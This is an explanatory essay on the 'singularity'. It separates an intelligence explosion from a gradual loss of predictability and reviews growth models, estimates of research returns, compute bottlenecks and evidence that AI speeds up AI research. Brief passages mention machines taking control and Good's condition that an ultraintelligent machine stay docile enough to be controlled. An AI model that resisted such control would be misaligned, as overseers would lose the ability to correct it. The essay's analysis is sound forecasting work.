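# Intelligence Explosion or Gradual Loss of Predictability: Two Views of Technological Change

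## The two claims and where they come from

People use the term "technological singularity" for at least two different claims about the future of technology. The first, called an intelligence explosion, is that artificial intelligence (AI) will become good enough to design better AI, which will design better AI in turn, until machine ability far exceeds human ability. The second, which can be called the "erosion of predictability", is that people are gradually losing their ability to foresee what technology will do. On this view, forecasts that once held for decades now hold for years and may later hold only for months, but there need not be a date when prediction suddenly fails.

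The intelligence explosion claim is about how fast capability grows, while the loss of predictability claim is about how far ahead people can see. Researchers test the first by measuring machines and the research that produces them, and the second by comparing old forecasts with what happened. The word "singularity" has obscured this difference for most of its history, largely because the writer who made it famous expected runaway progress and a failure of prediction to happen together.

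### One word for two ideas

The idea that prediction fails at some points is older than computing. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote of "singular points", and Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* repeats several of his examples: a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark that sets a forest alight, a small word that starts a war. At such a point, nobody can predict the outcome because a push too slight to notice determines which of two valleys the rock ends up in, not because of the pace of technology.

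The use of "singularity" for technological change traces back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. These gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Later writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary. He put the remark just before it in quotation marks and left this one without them. The sentence is also a thin basis for either claim. Ulam described accelerating progress and an end to familiar life, but he did not mention a machine that improves itself or say that nobody could foresee what came next.

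The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, though others had come close to it earlier. Nikola Danaylov's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012) quotes the editor R. Thornton, who wondered in 1847 whether calculating machines might one day think of a plan to remedy their own defects, and Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long and take control. Good supplied a mechanism, which he already had in 1959, according to Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), and he gave it its well-known form in 1965.

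Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He also thought that human survival depended on building one early, according to a line quoted on organism.earth. His argument is only about growth. Good never used the word "singularity", as Danaylov notes, and he was willing to make forecasts. He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

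Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, put the two ideas together. In a passage that Danaylov reproduces from the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as impenetrable as the middle of a black hole. Vinge (1993) set out the idea at length in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, through computers, networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, or improved human biology. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

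Vinge then followed Good in arguing that minds better than human would speed up progress, including the creation of still better minds in even less time. He quoted Good's argument with a condition that many quotations omit, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge added the claim about prediction, calling the event a singularity because it was "a point where our old models must be discarded". He also noted that von Neumann, judging by Ulam's report, had been thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

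Vinge's essay nonetheless contains an early description of foresight fading gradually. Science-fiction writers could once set their grandest inventions millions of years ahead, he wrote, but now found that their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable near future. New ideas had taken decades to reach the wider culture in the mid-1960s, but by 1993 they seemed to take about eighteen months, though Vinge conceded that he might only be losing his imagination with age. He took these changes as symptoms of an approaching event. Someone who holds the gradual view has to maintain that the same symptoms could appear and worsen without such an event.

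### Taking the word apart

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson sought a more critical examination of Vinge's idea than it had received. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on a mailing list for two weeks that September.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was one of the thirteen. His comment, *Singularity and Predictability*, listed at least three separate things that "singularity" might mean. "Verticality" is a point at which technological development becomes extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman AI. "Unpredictability", which he also called a "prediction horizon", is a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear which of them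 defined the word. If development became extremely fast and superhuman AI arrived, but people could still foresee a good deal, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had mistaken its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, though one worth clearing up. He doubted that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two did, and he thought it unfortunate that some people had made it a defining feature, because it tended to create a mental block.

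In his reply, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". The second claim is much weaker than saying that nothing can be predicted. Vinge also allowed for either a soft or a hard takeoff, and admitted that he liked to speculate about the world afterwards, usually after conceding that he was in no position to do so.

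Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion by its arguments into three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim. He was writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive |
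| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than human will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | To know what such a mind would do, one would have to be as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | Minds that can improve minds close a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process meets physical limits |

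Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was someone who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That person is trying to predict what a superhuman mind will do, which is impossible under the strong Event Horizon claim. They are also assuming that progress stays on its old curve, whereas in a strong intelligence explosion it would go much faster. None of the three schools is the same as the gradual view. Event Horizon comes closest, but it holds that foresight is lost only once a mind smarter than any human exists.

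Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the subject more finely. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings:

- accelerating change
- self-improving technology
- intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- prediction horizon
- phase transition, a shift to new forms of organisation
- complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection ends in a crisis
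- inflexion point, where growth begins to slow
- infinite progress, which few if any people think plausible

Sandberg saw three major groups among them, which he credited Bostrom with noticing first: accelerating change, prediction horizon, and intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He listed two possible causes of a prediction horizon, rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence, so foresight could fail before any superhuman mind exists. Sandberg also judged that historical data on the rate of change can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon.

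People still use the term "singularity" loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the world was now in the singularity, but he described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That description is closest to what Yudkowsky calls Accelerating Change.

### What a prediction horizon is

Bostrom's version, a point past which people can predict nothing, is too coarse for detecting a gradual loss of predictability. A better measure is the prediction horizon, defined as how far ahead a given observer can forecast a given quantity within a stated error. The horizon depends on the observer, the quantity and the error allowed. A chip engineer may be able to forecast transistor density further ahead than a journalist can. The same engineer may forecast density ten years out and have no idea which companies will be selling the chips. And a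 forecast that is good enough for someone who wants the right order of magnitude is useless to someone who needs it within 5 percent.

A simple case puts the pieces together. Let e₀ be the observer's error about the present, let errors grow exponentially at rate λ, and let E be the largest error the observer will tolerate. After time t the error is e₀ × exp(λt), so the horizon T is

T = ln(E / e₀) / λ

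If the initial error is 1 percent and doubles every year, an observer who tolerates an error of 16 percent can predict four years ahead. Measuring the present twice as accurately adds only one more year. If errors double every six months instead, the four years become two. Real forecasting errors may not grow this regularly, but the example shows what it would mean for predictability to erode. T would fall over time for many technologies and their effects, because errors grow faster or because people know the present less well, and it could fall a long way without ever reaching zero.

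In his obituary of von Neumann, Ulam recalled that his friend's forecasts of the political events that led to the Second World War, and of military events during it, were mostly "amazingly correct", but that his fear of another calamity almost immediately afterwards proved wrong. This is only a friend's recollection, but it illustrates how one observer, reasoning in much the same way throughout, could foresee some events and be badly wrong about others.

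### Growth and foresight can come apart

An explosion may or may not happen, and foresight may or may not hold up, which gives four combinations.

| | People can still see far ahead | Prediction horizons are short or shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | AI improves AI along a known curve, and forecasters can date the milestones | Vinge's singularity, with runaway progress and useless old models |
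| No intelligence explosion | Fast but steady growth, such as a measure of computer hardware that doubles on schedule | Slow or steady change that still surprises people |

In mathematical models, an intelligence explosion is often foreseeable. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, modelled a computer science community that machines join once they reach near-human ability. In Sandberg's working of the model, growth runs away 4.62 years after that milestone at one level of spending on AI, and 21.51 years after it at a hundredth of that level. Anyone who knew the inputs could calculate the date in advance. But people may not know the inputs well enough to do so, and the model doesn't describe the world after that date.

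Fast growth is easy to forecast when it is steady. Vinge based his thirty-year estimate for the singularity largely on the "amazingly steady" curve of computer hardware. He was using an old model to predict when the singularity would come, although he expected the old models to fail once it did.

Slow change can surprise people too. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year while human intelligence stays constant. People are poor at telling apart levels of intelligence below the human one, so machines seem to stand still for a long time and then seem to leap as they near the human level. An observer who goes by impressions gets very little warning, but one who can measure ability on a scale can predict when machines will catch up. If human ability is 100 on that scale, and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, the second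 observer can say at the outset that they will draw level in 45 years.

A prediction horizon can even arise without growth. Sandberg also reviews Hamacher's market model, in which the quantity on sale sets the next price and that price sets the next quantity. Depending on the supply and demand curves, the market settles down, repeats a cycle, or is chaotic, in which case small errors about its present state grow exponentially, as in the formula above. Hamacher found that a prediction horizon became more likely as the model's settings moved towards imitating the substitution of one thing for another. Neither this market nor the linear takeover is an example of erosion, which requires horizons to get shorter over the years. The linear takeover is one late surprise, and a market that has always been chaotic has always had a short horizon. Forecasting records are needed to tell whether horizons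 are getting shorter.

The view that predictability is being lost gradually, with no single break, has no founding text comparable to Good's or Vinge's. Readers have to piece it together from several authors. One is Alexander Chislenko, who commented in Hanson's discussion and announced its publication in November 1998 in *Singularity Discussion in Extropy Online* (Chislenko, 1998). Two others are Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum of the Global Brain Institute, whose thinking about AI Goertzel (2015) compared with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. An author who describes how foresight might fade does not necessarily consider that a bigger problem than an intelligence explosion.

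## How an intelligence explosion would work

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. But whether it would depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. Each machine might improve on its predecessor by less, until the gains become negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) points out that AI could even take over AI research completely without setting off an explosion, because ideas may become harder to find or some input other than intelligence may run short.

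### From better software to more researchers

Most recent work concerns a feedback loop in software. An AI company splits the computing power, or compute, of its chips between training new models, testing ideas and running finished models. Suppose its models learn to do its researchers' work of proposing changes to the training method, writing the code, running the tests and interpreting the results. Some of the changes make the software more efficient. If a model of a given ability now needs half as much compute to run, the company can use the chips it already owns to run twice as many copies, all looking for the next improvement.

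Small pieces of this loop already exist. For example, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on a language model, found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

The company could also use the gain to train a cleverer model with the same compute. Most mathematical models include only the number of copies, because nobody knows how to measure intelligence on a scale. Ord (2026) therefore says in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that they describe a "labour explosion" and not an intelligence explosion. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could always work on becoming more intelligent as well.

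Counting copies of an AI system can also exaggerate their effect. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak early language model, would arguably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If only the amount of research labour mattered, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

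### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive an intelligence explosion. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the ways people use trained models. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so more chips are made.

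The feedback loops run at very different speeds. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and refinements after training take much less time. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but at recent growth rates the industry would need about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. New chip factories take years to build. The 2026 article *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives these differences as a reason to concentrate on software, where an improved system can go back to work on research almost immediately.

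Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first, then chip design, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate the training data for it from their own work. Chip designers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, outside the AI companies, and have to test their ideas in the physical world. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

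A slower loop may still be stronger. The three authors put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent for software and chip technology together, and 90 percent for all three loops. The last figure is high because, if robots can build everything that robots need, doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, and any improvement in their design adds to that growth. Scarce raw materials could prevent this, although innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity. The percentages leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the overall chances are lower.

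So if software improvements don't produce an intelligence explosion, hardware improvements could still produce one later. That explosion would give more warning, because people would see the factories being built.

### When the loop accelerates

The usual model of the software loop adapts one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research going into it. The growth rate of A is then

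growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in one another's way: if λ is below 1, twice as many researchers working at once produce less than twice the progress. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If it is above 0, the same amount of research produces slower growth once the software is already good.

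With human researchers, R depends on hiring. Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if the returns parameter r = λ/β is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, AI still improves AI, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

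Suppose that the first doubling takes 6 months, and that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Efficiency has doubled, so there are twice as many researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.6, or 1.52. Ideas have become harder to find, which divides it by 2^0.5, or 1.41. The net effect is growth about 7 percent faster, so the next doubling takes 0.933 times as long, or 5.6 months. The one after that takes 5.2 months, and so on. These times add up to a finite total even if the list never ends:

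6 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 90 months, or about 7.5 years

At that date the model diverges, meaning that A becomes infinite. The table shows the results for other values of λ, with β still at 0.5.

| λ | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for the first ten doublings | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.072 | 7.0 years | Doublings keep lengthening |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 5.0 years | Exponential growth |
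| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.933 | 3.7 years | Diverges after about 7.5 years |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.758 | 1.9 years | Diverges after about 2.1 years |

Modest changes in λ move the date of divergence by years. The threshold at r = 1 matters less in the short run than the last column suggests. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and even the loop that fizzles, with r at 0.8, reaches that point in seven years. The gap is wider over twenty doublings, which take 5.6 years when r is 1.2 and about 21 years when r is 0.8.

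The argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require anything to become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes that it will, and compares the divergence to singularities in physics, which show where a model must break down and some effect that it leaves out must take over. Physical limits are one such effect. Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could improve by about 13 factors of ten (about 43 doublings) before reaching them, and that chip technology could add about 6 more and chip production about 5. In the example with λ at 0.6, the model reaches the software limit four to five months before it diverges.

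The time each round of improvement takes, or "generation time", may limit growth sooner. The equation assumes that each improvement contributes to research as soon as it exists. In the same example, the eleventh doubling takes three months, about as long as it now takes to train a leading model, and later doublings are shorter still. Ord proves that growth towards a vertical asymptote requires generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. If generation time has a fixed minimum, no asymptote is possible, however large the improvement in each generation.

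Growth can be very fast without becoming infinite at a finite date. Ord gives the example of an equation in which A grows at the rate A × log(A). A eventually overtakes every exponential curve, yet it stays finite at every date. The usual equation doesn't allow this, because any growth in it that keeps outpacing an exponential becomes infinite at a finite date. Evidence that AI progress was speeding up would therefore not be evidence that it was heading for a singularity in the mathematical sense.

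### Estimates of r

Over a period of steady growth, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. That makes it possible to estimate r from the years when people did the research. If efficiency doubled three times while research input doubled twice, r was 1.5.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison for several areas of AI and got a range of 1 to 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also writing for Forethought in 2025, started with data on computer vision, adjusted them for kinds of progress other than efficiency, and estimated r at 1.2. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found a value below 1 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, measured research input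 by the number of published papers and got values above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, compares growth in the efficiency of running AI models with growth in the staff of leading AI companies.

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
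| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running models, company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1, and the data behind them are poor. Tadepalli's figure is the ratio of two growth rates, 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for staff, which correspond to efficiency multiplying by about 2.5 a year and staff by about 2.4. The staff figure is fairly solid, but the efficiency figure pools four estimates that differ by a factor of more than ten. One, based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, is that efficiency multiplies by 3.2 a year. Another, based on retraining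 old model designs with and without particular innovations, is a gain of only about 9 percent a year, excluding gains that depend on the size of the model. Better knowledge of the efficiency growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model about whether an explosion happens.

Research input is hard to measure too. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a technique in language models that came from computer vision. A count of papers on language leaves out the work that produced it, and a count of one company's staff leaves out what the company learned from universities. If academic research grew more slowly than the companies did, a fuller count would show slower growth in input and a higher r. When they measure input by OpenAI's staff and compute instead of papers, their figures imply an r of about 0.96, half their other value for language models.

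A deeper problem is that all these numbers come from years when research staff at most roughly doubled annually and compute also grew quickly. An explosion in software alone would multiply research labour by thousands while the chips stayed the same. Ho and Whitfill think the Jones model could be badly wrong in that case, because it sets no limit on how much research can be done at once. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes.

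Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength differently. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise on an index of AI ability made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the current effect at roughly 9 percent and rising, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report.

### Do better minds find design harder?

Robin Hanson, who organised the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, objected that designing a better mind may get harder as the designers get smarter. The first designers make the easy improvements and leave the hard ones to their successors, who may need all their extra intelligence just to keep up. This is a sound reason to doubt Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The exponent β in the growth equation represents this rising difficulty, which slows the loop in every case but stops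 the acceleration only if β is larger than λ.

The philosopher David Thorstad developed the point in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is a strong claim that needs strong evidence, and that the history of research is evidence against it. His best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which took about 18 times as many researchers to sustain in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

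Those numbers show that ideas were getting harder to find, but not that returns were too low for an explosion. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. That is about five doublings of output for each doubling of input. Davidson and colleagues get the same ratio from historical data on computing power per dollar. The ratio would be lower if it counted only the thinking and left out the laboratories and equipment, and it will fall as chips approach physical limits, but it starts far above 1. Moore's law produced no explosion because people did the research, and faster chips did not increase the number of researchers.

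Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go. An intelligence explosion can still happen under those conditions. If each doubling of efficiency adds the same amount of ability, ability accelerates whenever the doublings come faster and faster, as they do when r is above 1. When r is 1 or less, his objection holds, and the gains in ability are steady or slowing.

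In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to use evidence from biology to work out what returns a mind gets from investing its intelligence in making itself more intelligent. He reasoned that if each step up in intelligence were far harder than the last, evolution should have slowed drastically on the way from the ancestors of chimpanzees to humans. Instead, a few million years of ordinary natural selection were enough, with no sign that the selection had to become exponentially stronger.

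This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns over that stretch of intelligence. It provides little evidence about returns above human level, and natural selection is not much like a research programme. What the comparison measures is also disputed, because people owe much of their advantage over chimpanzees to knowledge accumulated over generations rather than to individual brains. Yudkowsky presented the work as a way to frame the problem and gave no numerical estimate comparable to those of r.

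Thorstad's other main objection is that a process can only go as fast as its slowest essential part. AI might write code a million times faster than people do and still have to wait for a person to decide which experiment is worth running. Tadepalli models this bottleneck by dividing research into many tasks, some of which only people can do, and treating the tasks as hard to substitute for one another. In the model, the bottleneck is severe at first but eases quickly as the human share of tasks shrinks. If AI labour is unlimited on every task that AI can perform, research at Tadepalli's central setting is about 6 times as fast as with people alone when AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times as fast when it can do nine-tenths of them.

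Growth can keep accelerating only if AI efficiency improves fast enough (r above 1) and the share of tasks that need people shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates the second rate using the task time horizon, which is the length of task that AI models complete half the time, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If long tasks follow a regular statistical pattern, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. The resulting returns are 3.45, well above the required 1, although the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

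On these figures, the cost of running AI is more likely to stop an explosion than are the tasks AI cannot do. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model assumes the human share of research never reaches zero and leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

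### Whether research needs more chips

The most serious objection to an explosion in software alone may be that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same, most of the new researchers may end up waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, companies use about 2 percent more compute per worker when σ is 2, but only about 0.5 percent more when σ is 0.5, because they can't do much with extra compute without extra people. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, so the scarce input limits output.

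Whitfill and Wu worked out what this means for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the usual one, that r must exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 by enough to make up for the missing compute. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input, in which case r would have to be above 3. None of the central estimates is that high.
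- If σ is below 1, no positive β allows an explosion, however large r is. Ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI's help, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

They then tried to measure σ, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. In the simplest version, σ was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had responded by using much more of it per person, as they would if the two were substitutes.

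The second version assumes that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the leading models of the day, so the number of such experiments a company can afford is what matters. Because the models kept growing, the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

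The same data thus make an explosion either plausible or nearly impossible, depending on what counts as an experiment, and both estimates are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, with a third as much going to research as to training. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, which assumes that the number of leading-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

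One reply from people who expect an explosion is that more efficient software reduces the compute needed to run both experiments and AI researchers. If both inputs double whenever efficiency doubles, neither holds the other back, and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1. This argument assumes that researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, and it fails if experiments must grow with the leading models, because better algorithms then lead to larger models and larger experiments. Much therefore depends on whether AI researchers can learn from small experiments what will work in large models, and whether they get better at it.

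Another reply is based on history. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude since the early days of deep learning. If the two were strong complements, the scarcer one should have almost halted progress at some point, but it has not. This is evidence against a very low σ for compute in general. It is weaker evidence if the scarce input is experiments at the scale of the leading models, because the number of those experiments may not have changed nearly as much.

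Software progress may also speed up greatly before a bottleneck limits it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which σ is about 0.83, making compute and labour mild complements. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers could then make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. This limit is very sensitive to σ. If compute and labour have equal weight, lowering σ to 0.5 reduces the limit from about 30 times to 2.

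More of the same kind of data will not easily settle the matter, because companies have always bought chips and hired people at the same time. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments instead, such as randomly assigning researchers compute budgets of different sizes and measuring how much those with small budgets discover. They concede that testing whether a discovery still works at the largest scale would take as much compute as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford.

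### One project or a whole economy

An intelligence explosion could happen inside one organisation or spread across many. Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find the key insights, and that its AI would then rewrite itself and pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours. Hanson agreed that machine minds could make growth enormously faster, with the world economy doubling in months or less. But he thought progress comes from many small innovations that organisations trade, copy and build on, so he expected the whole economy to speed up together rather than one small team to outgrow the rest of the world combined.

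The borrowing that complicates estimates of r supports Hanson's view. Important techniques in language models came from computer vision, and AI companies draw on university research, so the improvements have not come from one place. The compute objection also counts against Yudkowsky's version, because a project that needs large experiments cannot get far ahead of everyone else using only the chips it started with.

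Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind. If efficiency doubles every six months, a rival three months behind has software about 70 percent as efficient as the leader's. If it doubles every month, the rival's software is only one-eighth as efficient. A lead that means little today could become decisive if the rival cannot copy the leader's software in the meantime.

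Who gains power would also depend on which feedback loop drives the explosion. Davidson and colleagues expect a software-only explosion to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If the explosion also required better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. An explosion that also required building new factories would spread power more widely still, and might heavily involve China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and looser regulation.

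## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

People who say that AI is speeding up AI research may mean that it helps researchers, that progress has become faster, or that progress keeps accelerating because better models speed up further research. Only the last is an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company's best model gains 10 points a year on some scale of ability. If researchers now write code in half the time but the model still gains 10 points a year, AI helps them without speeding up progress. If the gain rises to 20 points a year and stays there, progress is faster, perhaps because of AI, but this is not an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, the yearly gain would rise to 20 points, then 40, then 80, because the models produced after each increase would make the next one possible.

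As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that AI helps researchers, and fairly good evidence that progress has sped up at one company, Anthropic. Nobody has yet shown that the speed-up sustains itself.

### How much the help is worth

The most detailed figures on AI's help with research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November. They concern agents, AI systems that carry out a task on their own over many steps. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the median researcher used $2,400 worth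 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000.

These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they probably leave out work that nobody expected an agent to manage. If researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, the rise from 23 to 46 percent understates the improvement.

Saving a lot of time on some tasks may speed up research only a little. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and the other half stays as slow as before, an AI that writes code instantly can at most double the pace. More code may also not lead to more discoveries. One commenter on an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often. In September, OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). Its researchers were writing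 code faster and running more experiments, but it expected overall progress to lag behind those measures because research has many other potential bottlenecks. People there still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

Asking researchers how much faster they work does not settle whether AI is speeding up AI research. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (how long tasks take) and value (what a person's team or managers would find worthwhile). The two can differ because people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that were not worth doing before. METR (2026) had also concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

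Controlled trials, by contrast, tend to underestimate how much AI speeds up work. When METR compared software developers working with and without AI, some developers declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR (2026) therefore considered its result a probable lower bound, and expected the problem to get worse as developers relied more on AI.

### Longer tasks

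METR's task time horizon avoids these problems by measuring what AI can do instead of how much it helps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists to do most of the tasks and records how long they take, then runs an AI agent on each task six times. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If b is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the agent has an 80 percent chance on a half-hour task and a 33 percent chance on a four-hour task. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent spends on it, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they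 complete.

METR's original data showed the horizon of the leading models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, rather than a little more than threefold. The leading horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

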